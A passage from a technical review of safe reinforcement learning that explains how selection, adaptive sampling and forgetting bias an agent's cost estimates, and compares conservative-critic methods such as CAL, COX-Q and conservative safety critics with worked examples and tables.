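If all outcomes of an action share one error, the error shifts the whole distribution, and the estimated CVaR equals that error. The lowest of ten such errors averages −1.54, so the chosen action's estimated CVaR is about 1.5 too low on average.

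The table shows results between these extremes. The correlation is between the errors of any two outcomes of the same action, and errors of different actions remain independent.

| Correlation of errors within an action | Average error in the chosen action's CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −1.5 |

The correlation of the errors determines whether the net bias is an overestimate or an underestimate. With ten actions, the two biases cancel at a correlation of about 0.75. A wider search gives selection more influence, so they cancel at a lower correlation, about 0.52 with 100 actions and 0.39 with 1,000. Training a policy can amount to comparing very many alternatives, which makes an underestimate more likely.

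A neural critic's errors are probably substantially correlated within an action, because critics tend to make similar errors on similar inputs. If an action leads to many similar states, the critic may underestimate the costs of all of them together. But selection has less effect if the errors are also shared across actions. An error common to all ten actions changes every CVaR equally, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

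### Evidence from portfolio choice

Investors who minimise expected shortfall face the same problem when they choose a portfolio from past returns. Recorded returns are usually accurate, so noise does little to raise the estimated shortfall, while small-sample bias and selection bias both lower it.

*Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) calculates how far the estimated risk of an optimised portfolio can depart from its real risk. It assumes that all assets have independent, normally distributed returns with the same mean and spread, so the best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. An investor who doesn't know this picks the portfolio with the lowest expected shortfall in the data, and puts too much money into assets that happened to do well together.

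The table applies their equations to the average of the worst 2.5% of returns. Both risks are relative to the lowest risk an investor with perfect knowledge could achieve.

| Observations per asset | Estimated risk | Real risk | Real risk divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.46 | 2.8 |

Caccioli and colleagues report that as the number of observations per asset falls toward two, the estimated risk approaches zero while the real risk grows without limit.

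This happens because some combination of assets can by chance beat the others at every recorded moment. Buying that combination and betting against the rest then appears to offer unlimited profits without risk. Caccioli and colleagues allow unlimited bets of this kind. Banning them would stop the estimated risk from falling without limit, though the chosen portfolio could still vary widely between datasets.

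An investor needs a lot of data even far from this breakdown. With 100 assets, keeping the real risk within 10% of the minimum takes 3,500 observations, or about 14 years of daily returns. More data is needed when risk is measured over a narrower tail. Keeping the real risk within 5% of the minimum takes 26 observations per asset for the worst 30% of returns, 33 for the worst 10% and 72 for the worst 2.5%. An investor who knows that returns are normally distributed, and only has to estimate their means and spreads, needs about 680 observations to meet the 10% target with 100 assets.

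The calculation uses a method from statistical physics that lacks a rigorous proof in this setting, but its results matched simulations. The estimates were worse in simulations with heavier tails. *Minimizing Shortfall* (2011) also found that estimation error matters more for expected shortfall than for volatility, because most of the data serve only to identify the largest losses.

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, call an optimisation robust if a very small error in the model causes only a small change in the risk of the chosen position. They find that minimising expected shortfall is generally robust, while minimising value-at-risk is not. This result seems more favourable to expected shortfall than that of Cont and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, who favoured value-at-risk. Cont and colleagues compared the two measures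 on a fixed position, but Embrechts and colleagues argue that investors adapt their positions to whichever measure applies.

In a variation on the toy world, an agent minimises the cost at the border of the worst 1% of outcomes and ignores anything rarer. It may accept a policy with an estimated 0.99% chance of a disaster that costs 100, because the cost at the border is still 0. If the true chance is 1.01%, the cost there jumps to 100, while the CVaR at 1% rises only from 99 to 100.

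The two findings on expected shortfall are compatible because they concern errors of different sizes. Embrechts and colleagues show that the damage disappears as the model error shrinks to zero. Caccioli and colleagues calculate the damage when data are limited and the error is large. An optimisation that is robust in Embrechts and colleagues' sense can therefore still produce a portfolio whose true risk is nearly three times the estimate.

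An agent is usually closer to the limited-data case. If costs are never negative, it cannot push its estimated tail cost below zero, but it can find a policy whose record happens to contain no disasters. Suppose each of ten policies leads to a disaster 1% of the time, and the agent has 200 independent runs of each. The chance that at least one policy has no recorded disasters is 76%. An agent that minimises estimated CVaR will choose such a policy, whose estimated tail cost is 0 but whose true CVaR at the 1% level is 100.

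## Why exaggerated costs persist once the agent avoids a state

When an agent picks the option with the lowest estimated cost, the options it rejects tend to be those whose costs it has overestimated. If the agent keeps collecting data, it corrects underestimates by visiting those options and observing their true costs, but it avoids options whose costs it has overestimated and so gathers no evidence of its mistake.

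### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, hot or cold. They argue that people and organisations can come to avoid risky and unfamiliar options without disliking risk, just by repeating whatever has worked so far.

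In the simplest case, an action has a true cost of 0, and each try gives a measurement with normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The agent tries the action once, and tries it again only if the first measurement was below 0. Its final estimate is the average of its measurements.

Half the time the first measurement is positive. It averages 0.80 in these cases, and the agent never revises its estimate because it then avoids the state. In the other half the first measurement averages −0.80, and the second, which averages 0, brings the estimate to −0.40. Over both cases the estimate is on average (0.80 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.20 too high, even though each measurement is unbiased.

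More patience makes this worse. If the agent keeps trying the action until its running average rises above 0, it eventually gives up with probability 1, and its final estimate is always too high. Half of such agents give up after the first try, 82% within ten tries and 94% within 100. Their final estimates average about 0.47.

The same thing happens with rare disasters. Suppose an agent repeats the toy world's policy, with its 0.1% chance of disaster per run, and abandons it after the first disaster. The estimated frequency is then 1 divided by the number of runs. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for experiments that end at the first occurrence of an event with probability p:

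average estimated frequency = p × log(1/p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.1% this is 0.69%, about seven times the true frequency, and 63% of agents end up with an estimate that is too high. Until the disaster, each agent's estimate was 0. A single run therefore usually turns a missed catastrophe into an exaggerated one, and the agent then stops collecting the data that would lower the estimate.

Exaggerated costs last longer when the estimate weights the tail. If one of n runs has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, the estimated mean cost is 100/n, which falls to 10 after ten runs. The estimated CVaR at 1% is 10,000/n once n exceeds 100, so it takes 1,000 runs to fall to 10. An agent that limits the CVaR to 10 therefore needs a hundred times as many runs to find the action acceptable as one that limits the mean to 10, and it is unlikely to make them while the action appears to break the limit.

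Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes the learner choose an option less often, rather than avoid it completely. He also found that most Bayesian learners, who combine the data with prior beliefs, underestimate an option's value. With a correct prior, Bayesian learners are still right on average however the data were collected, but a majority can be somewhat too pessimistic while a minority are much too optimistic.

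*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes a reinforcement learning agent that attacked a simulated computer network and had 1 subtracted from its reward for every invalid action. The agent then took only actions that were always valid. It never chose the "connect" action, many versions of which were invalid, and it scored 0. The penalties were real, but the agent also avoided the valid connections, so it gathered no evidence about which of them would have earned a reward. The researchers trained all later agents without the penalty.

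### Bias in adaptively collected data

Statisticians study this problem with multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the outcome of its pick. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the average recorded reward of every option tends to be too low under two conditions. Translated into costs, the conditions are:

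- If the agent would pick an action given its average recorded cost, it would also pick it if that average were lower and everything else stayed the same.
- When the agent does not pick an action, that action's recorded costs have no influence on which of the others it picks.

After any number of rounds fixed in advance, it then holds for every action that:

E[average recorded cost] ≥ true cost

The two sides are equal only if the action's own recorded costs do not affect how often the agent tries it. The theorem covers agents that always pick the action with the best average so far, agents that sometimes pick at random, and agents that favour actions they have rarely tried.

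In a worked example by Nie and colleagues, an agent tries two actions once each, then retries the one with the better outcome, or the first if they tie. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of disaster. By their formulas, the estimated frequency averages 0.15% for the first action and almost exactly 0.1% for the second. The agent normally retries the first action, but a disaster there usually makes it switch to the second. It almost never retries the second action anyway, so a disaster there hardly changes how much data it collects on that action.

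Shin and colleagues consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because the theorem concerns an option and a stopping time that are fixed in advance. In practice, a learner may use the data to decide when to stop and which option to report, as well as which option to try next. Shin and colleagues treat these three decisions separately and call each one optimistic if good outcomes from an option make the decision more favourable to that option. The table gives the direction of the bias when only one of the decisions depends on the data.

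| Optimistic decision | Estimated value | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: try an option more often if it looks good | Too low | Too high |
| Stopping: end the experiment sooner if an option looks good | Too high | Too low |
| Choosing: report the option that looks best | Too high | Too low |

The first row is the hot stove effect, which turns chance errors into lasting phantom catastrophes. The other two rows describe effects that lead to missed catastrophes. A developer tends to underestimate the danger when they end a safety test as soon as the record looks clean enough, or when they report the cost of the safest-looking policy (the selection bias described in the previous section).

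Shin and colleagues also derive a formula for the size of the bias for a fixed option:

bias of the average cost = −Cov(average cost, number of tries) / E[number of tries]

In the smallest case above, the agent makes 1.5 tries on average, and the covariance between its estimate and its number of tries is about −0.3. Dividing the size of the covariance by the average number of tries gives the bias of 0.2. The total recorded cost is unbiased, since it averages 0.80 in half of cases and −0.80 in the other half. The estimate is biased because it divides the negative total by two tries and the positive total by one.

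When all three decisions depend on the data, the biases oppose each other. For lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best of several options, Shin and colleagues proved that the estimated value of the reported option is always too high on average, so its estimated cost would be too low. They confirmed this with 10,000 simulated runs in each of three settings.

A single agent can therefore overestimate some costs and underestimate others. Suppose it tries two actions once each, both with a true cost of 0 and the usual error, and then retries the one that looked less costly. The rejected action's estimate is 0.56 too high on average and stays there. The other estimate starts 0.56 too low on average, and the retry halves that error to 0.28. An audit will tend to find underestimated costs among the actions an agent takes and exaggerated costs among those it avoids.

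### The price of correcting a miss

An agent corrects an underestimated cost by incurring it. If the cost is small and frequent, a few bad outcomes correct the estimate and do little harm. But an agent that has missed a possible catastrophe corrects its estimate after the catastrophe happens.

The correction of a missed catastrophe may also come late, because the agent can go thousands of runs without a disaster when disasters are as rare as in the toy world. Each of those runs appears to confirm that the action is safe. If the agent expects a catastrophe in a harmless state, one visit would reveal the error without harm, but the agent has no reason to make that visit.

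Some disasters also end the learning by destroying the agent and its records, so only agents that avoided them leave logs. After 200 runs of the toy world's policy, 82% of agents survive, and their logs contain no disasters. A designer who trains the next agent on those logs will estimate the frequency of disaster as zero, however many agents contributed. Counting the lost agents and their runs removes this bias, if someone kept a record outside the agent.

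### Forgetting catastrophes

An estimate in a lookup table stays the same while the agent avoids the state. But in a neural network, the same weights produce the estimates for all states, so training on one state can change the estimate for another. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that DQN agents can forget a catastrophe because they have learned to avoid it.

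DQN trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. As the policy improves, the agent encounters fewer catastrophes, and newer experience replaces the old catastrophes in the buffer. The training data then does little to keep the estimated cost of the dangerous state high, and the policy can drift back to that state. Keeping all past experience only slows this down, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the training data.

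Lipton and colleagues built a simple test called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. The DQN agent quickly learned to stay clear of the edge. With further training, it switched to always moving uphill and kept dying periodically. On Cart-Pole, a standard pole-balancing task, catastrophes settled at a constant rate instead of disappearing.

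One remedy was a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, kept in separate stores, and the dangerous ones are never discarded. The agent subtracts a multiple of the predicted probability from its training target. On Adventure Seeker, all agents with this addition stopped dying within 14 runs. On the Atari game Seaquest, the addition raised the reward but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. Replaying catastrophic states more often, without the second network, did not help.

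On Cart-Pole, the second network had to predict danger early. In the bad runs, it did so only in the last five steps, when the agent could no longer save the pole. The remedy therefore relies on predicting high costs in states that are not yet catastrophic. Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also makes danger look more common than it is, and a permanent store keeps any false alarm that enters it.

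Later studies confirm that agents forget, but they measure lost skills. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, an algorithm that discards its data after each update, lost the first skill soon after training switched to the second task. SAC, which has a replay buffer of a million steps, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data had overwritten half of the experience from the first task. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks reduced PPO's forgetting only slightly.

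*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that limit cost on simulated robots that repeatedly lose and regain legs. It measured forgetting as the drop in reward when a condition returned, relative to the reward gained by learning it. Forgetting for CPO, described in the previous section, was 0.59 on a two-legged robot and 0.30 on a four-legged one, compared with 0.24 and 0.02 for PPO, which ignores cost. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) also found that CPO forgot much more on the two-legged robot than on the four-legged one.

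Coursey and colleagues conclude that safety and remembering are fundamentally in tension. The evidence in their figures is less clear, because two other methods that limit cost forgot about as much as PPO on both robots. The robot tests also don't measure whether the agent forgot a danger, because the cost was a penalty for running too fast, and a robot that forgets how to run incurs less of it. Lipton and colleagues' experiments remain more direct evidence on forgotten catastrophes, although they used small problems and an old algorithm.

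Forgetting can also remove phantoms. If an exaggerated estimate fades, the agent returns and finds the state harmless. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in people and organisations. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with less reliable recall reduces the bias against options that first looked bad, but it makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

### The two errors compared in people

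*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) reports an experiment comparing the hot stove effect with the tendency to overlook rare outcomes. Fujikawa asked 42 students in Kyoto to choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times in each of three problems. They saw only the payoff of the button they pressed and had to learn the odds from experience.

| Problem | Button with the higher average | Other button | Chose the higher average | Earlier study |
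|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points (80%) or 0 | 3 points for certain | 48% | 63% |
| 2 | 4 points (20%) or 0 | 3 points (25%) or 0 | 55% | 51% |
| 3 | 32 points (10%) or 0 | 3 points for certain | 22% | 28% |

In Problem 1, the bad outcome, a zero, is the less common one. People who rely on a few outcomes will often overlook the zeros and press the risky button, while people who avoid whatever has just given them a bad outcome will press the certain one. In the earlier study, by Barron and Erev, people chose the risky button 63% of the time, so overlooking the zeros appeared to be the stronger tendency. Fujikawa found 48% and concluded that the two tendencies are about equally important. In Problem 3, both tendencies favour the certain button, and most people chose it.

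In Problem 1, a learner that saw the outcomes of both buttons and went by the latest one would choose the risky button 80% of the time. A learner that sees only the outcomes of the buttons it presses, tries both once and then always presses the one with the better average has a 75% chance of eventually abandoning the risky button for good, even if it stays with that button in a tie. The students chose the risky button 48% of the time on average, which is between these two learners.

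Students varied widely around that average. In Fujikawa's individual data, 24 students chose the risky button more than half the time and 18 less than half. Three pressed it only once, which fits the hot stove effect if they got a zero. Two never pressed it, so a bad experience with it cannot explain their choice. The claim of equal importance is tentative, because the variation between students gives the average a standard error of about 5 percentage points and the 15-point gap between the two studies compares different groups of people.

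The result does not carry over directly to catastrophes, which are easier to miss than an outcome with a 20% chance. Someone who presses the risky button 20 times has only a 1% chance of never seeing a zero. If the chance of a zero were 0.1% per press, 67% of people would see none in 400 presses, and so could not overreact to one. As a disaster becomes rarer, more learners miss it and fewer exaggerate it.

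### What exploration, replay and simulation change

Continued exploration weakens the hot stove effect by sending the agent back to options that look bad. Nie and colleagues compared a learner that always picks the option with the best average with lil'UCB, which also gives weight to the uncertainty about each option. Over 500 rounds with three options, the bias in the estimate for the best option soon approached zero under lil'UCB but levelled off at a nonzero value for the other learner. Estimates for the inferior options could stay biased under both.

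Random exploration can take a long time to return to an avoided action. If an agent explores on 2% of its steps and has ten actions in a state, it tries each avoided action about once in 500 visits to that state. Exploration also exposes the agent to real hazards. In the earlier example of faulty labels, the data included about 50 harmless states and ten real disasters, all labeled dangerous. Visiting each of them once would show which were harmless but cause ten disasters. Before an agent tests its worst predictions directly, it needs a safer way to check them, such as a second sensor or a human inspection.

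Replaying old data reduces forgetting but adds no new evidence about a state the agent avoids. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four parking tasks throughout training, all three algorithms retained every skill they could learn separately. Replay can also slow learning. In Coursey and colleagues' test on the two-legged robot, the replay method forgot least, with a score of 0.17, but earned about a quarter of PPO's reward. Replay may even do harm when a cost is exaggerated, because it repeatedly trains the critic on the same misleading record.

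Simulation can supply new evidence if it does not depend on the agent's own experience. An engineer's model of a robot can show what happens in an avoided state without risking the robot, as long as the model is accurate there. A world model learned from the agent's own data has no recent information about that state and may repeat the critic's mistake. Such a world model may not prevent forgetting either. In Nolle and colleagues' experiment, Drama, which uses a world model, lost its first parking skill about as soon as PPO did.

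Pooling the raw records of many agents also reduces the error. In the smallest case above, averaging the agents' final estimates leaves the error at 0.2, however many agents there are. Dividing their total recorded cost by their total number of tries brings the error towards zero, because agents with low first measurements contribute more tries and so get more weight.

The most complete remedy is for the agent to observe the outcomes of options it did not choose, for instance through sensors that monitor a place it avoids. Its choices then no longer determine what it learns, and the hot stove effect disappears. Fujikawa notes that most of the clearest cases of people underweighting rare events come from experiments that removed this effect, by showing the payoffs of both options or by allowing or requiring people to sample both. An agent with full feedback can likewise miss a disaster too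 rare to appear in its data.

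## Corrections that raise cost estimates, and what they give up

An agent that corrects its underestimates only after incurring the costs can learn about a catastrophe too late. Designers therefore often raise the critic's estimates. MICE does this near states where the agent has already incurred a cost. Other methods add a margin that depends on how uncertain the critic is, or on how far the policy has moved from the recorded actions. All of these methods risk giving up reward, because higher estimates can also rule out safe policies.

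### An upper bound from several critics

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first measured how far a common algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, underestimates cost. It trains on stored experience to maximise:

estimated reward − λ × (estimated cost − limit)

The penalty weight λ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so a small error in the estimate can move λ the wrong way. For example, if the limit is 25, the true cost is 26, and the estimate is 24, then λ falls even though the policy breaks the limit.

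Wu and colleagues approximated the true cost by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. On both tasks they plotted, SAC-Lagrangian severely underestimated the cost and did poorly at staying within the limit. They attribute this to the selection of low estimates, which gets worse when the stored data come from older policies.

Their own algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), replaces the single estimate with an upper bound from an ensemble, a group of separately trained critics:

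upper bound = mean of the critics' predictions + k × their standard deviation

The critics share a design and training data, and differ only in their random initial weights. Suppose four critics predict costs of 18, 20, 22 and 24 for a policy. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the upper bound (the mean plus k standard deviations) is 22.1 with k = 0.5 and 25.5 with k = 2. If the limit is 25 and the true cost is 21, using k = 2 rejects a safe policy.

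If the bound is never below the true cost, every policy that appears to meet the limit does meet it. But some safe policies will appear to exceed the limit, so the agent searches only part of the set of safe policies and may miss the best one.

CAL's second ingredient narrows this gap during training. It replaces λ in the policy update with:

adjusted λ = λ + c × (upper bound − limit), or 0 if this is negative

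With λ = 2 and c = 10, the adjusted weight is 3 if the bound is 0.1 above the limit, 1 if it is 0.1 below, and 0 if it is 0.2 or more below. The policy returns quickly when it crosses the limit and soon stops reducing costs once it is back inside, so it swings less and stays close to one good solution. The agent then collects more data about that solution, and the standard deviation of the critics' predictions falls. As the margin shrinks, the agent can try policies closer to the true limit.

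Wu and colleagues prove the stabilising part of this argument for an idealised, continuous form of training, assuming c is large enough and the policy is already near a local optimum. On two example tasks, the standard deviation fell towards zero and the upper bound approached the true cost. Setting c to 0 caused severe swings in performance, while a very large c made reward improve more slowly.

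Wu and colleagues also varied k. Higher values generally lowered the cost, but values that were too high reduced the reward. With k = 0, the agent broke the limit far more often, and on two of the navigation tasks it never settled on a policy within the limit. They used k = 0.5 on every benchmark task except one, where they used 0.8. Results depended less on the number of critics, although a larger ensemble helped on a harder task.

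A four-week test on an advertising platform suggests that caution need not reduce reward much. The policy bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and changed only once a week. In the last two weeks, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. Its rate of missing the advertisers' target returns was 17–18%, compared with 19–23% for the others. The upper bound reduced violations, but they remained common.

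### Dropping the lowest cost quantiles

Li and Kooij's COX-Q algorithm uses five distributional critics. Each outputs a list of quantiles, which are levels that the future cost stays below with given probabilities. COX-Q pools the lists, sorts them and can drop the lowest values before averaging. If the pooled values are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, the average is 2, and dropping the two zeros raises it to about 3.3. The trimming described earlier drops the highest values instead, which lowers the estimate.

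In the robot running tasks, each critic had 25 quantiles and COX-Q dropped five values. If those five come from the whole pool of 125, and no predicted cost is negative, dropping them raises the average by at most about 4% per update. The increase can grow over repeated updates as estimates pass from state to state.

Dropping low values cannot reveal a disaster that none of the quantiles represent. With 25 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is the cost that 98% of outcomes do not exceed. If an action has a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs 100, and otherwise costs 0, all 25 correct quantiles are 0, and so is their average, however many the algorithm drops.

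Li and Kooij dropped low quantiles only in the running tasks. They warn that dropping too many values can hold back learning when costs and rewards are sparse, as they were in the navigation tasks, so there they kept every quantile and trained the policy with a CVaR-based upper bound instead. COX-Q also limits how far the agent explores when the predicted cost is high, so its results do not isolate the effect of the cost estimates.

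On four running robots, COX-Q earned high rewards and its test costs soon fell to near zero, while its training costs stayed close to the limit. The paper gives that limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another. On five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, COX-Q matched or beat the rewards of the other off-policy methods, with the clearest gains on the three hardest tasks. Its costs ended below the limit, and the average error in its cost estimates approached zero. The other methods' estimates were either too conservative or unstable.

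The third benchmark was simulated driving, with 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The ORAC variant in the table uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q but does not limit cost while exploring.

| Scenario | Outcome | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC variant | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
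| Intersection | Test collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had about half as many test collisions as CAL in two of the three scenarios, but CAL had fewer unsafe events during training in all three. The ORAC variant failed to finish 44% of its overtaking runs but collided about as often as COX-Q, so its extra caution made it almost no safer. These comparisons use only one training run per method.

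No method met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode, which Li and Kooij set low to keep the agent in the region it treats as unsafe. With each collision or departure from the road adding 10 to the cost, COX-Q's average test cost was about 0.5 when overtaking, 0.07 at the intersection and 0.1 at the T-junction.

Li and Kooij caution that their exploration limit assumes accurate cost estimates. Early in training, the critics lack data, so the agent can underestimate the cost of exploring and exceed the limit.

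### Raising predictions for the policy's own actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, raise estimates without measuring disagreement between critics. Their critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Training minimises:

w × (mean prediction for recorded actions − mean prediction for the policy's actions) + ½ × mean squared error

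The first part pushes predictions up for actions the current policy takes and down for actions in the record. In a lookup table, setting the derivative to zero gives:

prediction = usual training target + w × (π / β − 1)

Here π is the probability that the policy takes the action in that state, and β is the action's share of the record. Suppose the record contains two actions equally often, and the policy now takes the first 90% of the time. The correction raises the first action's cost estimate by 0.8w and lowers the second's by 0.8w. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate rises by 0.64w. The method is therefore cautious on average but not for every action, since it lowers the second action's estimate even if the policy avoids that action because it is dangerous.

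Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the predicted failure probability against a threshold. If the prediction is too high, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest prediction.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability:

failure probability ≤ χ + sampling error − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × A / (1 − γ)²

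The designer sets χ, the allowed failure probability, and δ, which limits how much one update can change the policy. Δ is the average overestimate, and A is the largest average change in failure risk from following the new policy for one step. A larger overestimate lowers the bound on real failures.

The bound is very loose at ordinary settings. The proof uses a worst-case value of 2 for A. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, bringing the bound down to χ would require an overestimate of about 28, which is impossible because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee could hold only if δ were below about 0.00005, which would mean much smaller policy updates.

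A second theorem covers the price in learning speed. It limits how far the policy's reward can remain below the best possible after T updates, and one term in that limit is proportional to:

K = (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ) × γ / (1 − γ)²

A stricter χ raises K, which slows the guaranteed progress. But with the same example values, the second part of K is about 5,600, while the first part cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore proves that the trade-off exists, but not that it is large.

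Experiments on simulated robots are better evidence. Stricter values of χ led to fewer failures in every environment plotted, but the reward grew more slowly. The method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches, with similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred with χ = 0, mostly because the critic was inaccurate early in training, and fell quickly after about 500 episodes.

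### Upper bounds when the data are fixed

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same upper bound as CAL for an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset. It uses four critics and k = 2, which gives a much wider margin than CAL's usual k = 0.5. The agent cannot gather new data to bring the critics' predictions closer together, so the margin may stay wide.

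The method first trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, then penalises the new policy for departing from them. Each training step improves reward if the upper bound is well below the cost limit, and reduces cost if the bound is well above it. Near the limit, the step combines the two aims in a way that limits conflict between them.

The table gives normalised reward followed by normalised cost for four simulated robots. A cost of 1 or less is within the limit, and a negative reward is lower than that of the worst recorded episode. CPQ is an earlier method that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions.

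| Robot | Imitation of the data | CPQ | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 / 4.36 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 / 19.04 | 0.71 / 14.70 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76 / 12.14 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 0.78 / 5.38 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

Guo and colleagues kept all four robots within the limit and gave up between 5% and 12% of the reward from imitation. CPQ incurred no cost with Ant but earned a very poor reward, and with HalfCheetah its cost was nearly fifteen times the limit. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions can evidently leave an agent too cautious on one task and unsafe on another.

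These results do not isolate the effect of the upper bound. The penalty for departing from the data also restrains the policy, and a separate training term raises the cost critic's predictions. The ablations vary the cost limit and the strength of the imitation penalty, but not k.

### Hazards that every critic misses

An ensemble can even make estimates less cautious if the designer adds the margin at the wrong stage. Many algorithms train all the critics on one shared target that already includes the margin. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) warns that this can produce optimistic estimates.

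For example, suppose a model fits a straight line to the costs at positions 0 and 1 and extends it to position 2. Its prediction at 2 is twice the cost at 1, minus the cost at 0, so adding a margin of 10 to the target at 0 lowers that prediction by 10. CAL avoids this problem by training each critic on its own target and adding the margin afterwards.

Even separate targets leave a more basic weakness, which is that the standard deviation measures only how much the critics' errors differ, so an error they all share adds nothing to the margin. Suppose five critics all predict 0 for one of the toy world's disasters. The mean and standard deviation are both 0, so the upper bound is 0 for any k and the disaster is missed. Now suppose that for an unfamiliar harmless state, four critics predict 0 and the fifth predicts 5. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so raising k from 0.5 to 2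 raises the upper bound from 2 to 5, which makes the phantom catastrophe worse.

Errors that the critics partly share cause a milder form of the same problem. The table shows how often the upper bound is at least as high as the true cost when the ensemble is large and each critic's error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Correlation between critics' errors | k = 0.5 | k = 2 | k needed for 97.7% |
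|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 97.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 75% | 6 |
| 0.99 | 52% | 58% | 20 |

If the correlation is 0.99 near hazards and 0.5 in unfamiliar harmless states, a k of 20 covers most of the hazards. But it also adds about 14 times the typical error to the estimate for each of those harmless states. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the shared errors average to zero. After training on cautious logs, the shared error probably makes cost estimates too low near unseen hazards.

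Several experiments fit this account, although none directly tests a hazard that all the critics miss. Wu and colleagues found that CAL's upper bound did not overestimate the cost early in training on PointButton2, a navigation task with sparse costs. It did overestimate the cost on a running task, where the cost was the robot's speed and so gave feedback at every step. In the test described earlier, Gao and colleagues still found some underestimation with two critics and attributed it to correlated errors.

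Li and Kooij (2026) likewise found that costs were underestimated early in the navigation tasks, which led the agents to break the limit. They concluded that with sparse costs, this bias was a greater obstacle than the method of exploration. They also warned that training all the critics on pooled quantiles makes their updates highly correlated, which may suppress disagreement about unfamiliar actions.

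Ensembles can still work well once the agent has encountered the relevant costs often enough. COX-Q's error approached zero as training continued, and on CAL's two example tasks the upper bound came close to the true cost. But the navigation tasks allowed a cost of 10 per episode, so these agents had far more costly events to learn from than an agent facing one disaster in a thousand runs.

The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues partly avoids the problem because its correction does not depend on ensemble disagreement. When they compared it with a similar safety critic that used an ensemble, both eventually brought failures close to zero, but the conservative critic did so much earlier. However, its correction still depends on how often the policy takes an action, not on how dangerous the action is.

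Li and Kooij suggest making the critics more diverse, for instance with random priors. Random priors add a different fixed, untrained network to each critic, so the critics' predictions vary wherever training has not made them agree. This should raise the upper bound for some hazards that all the critics would otherwise miss. It would also raise the bound for unfamiliar harmless states, because the random networks contain no information about which states are dangerous.

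### Choosing k

The most direct check on k is to compare the upper bound with the average cost of fresh episodes under the current policy. k may be too low if the bound is often below the measured cost, and too high if the bound stays far above it as data accumulate. The comparison should be made separately for different groups of states, because phantoms and misses can cancel in the overall average.

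This check needs enough episodes to include the costs being estimated. If no disaster occurs in them, a correct estimate looks too high, and a designer who lowers k in response removes protection the agent needs. MICE can do the same when it adjusts β. Placing known hazards in a simulator gives a better test for rare disasters.

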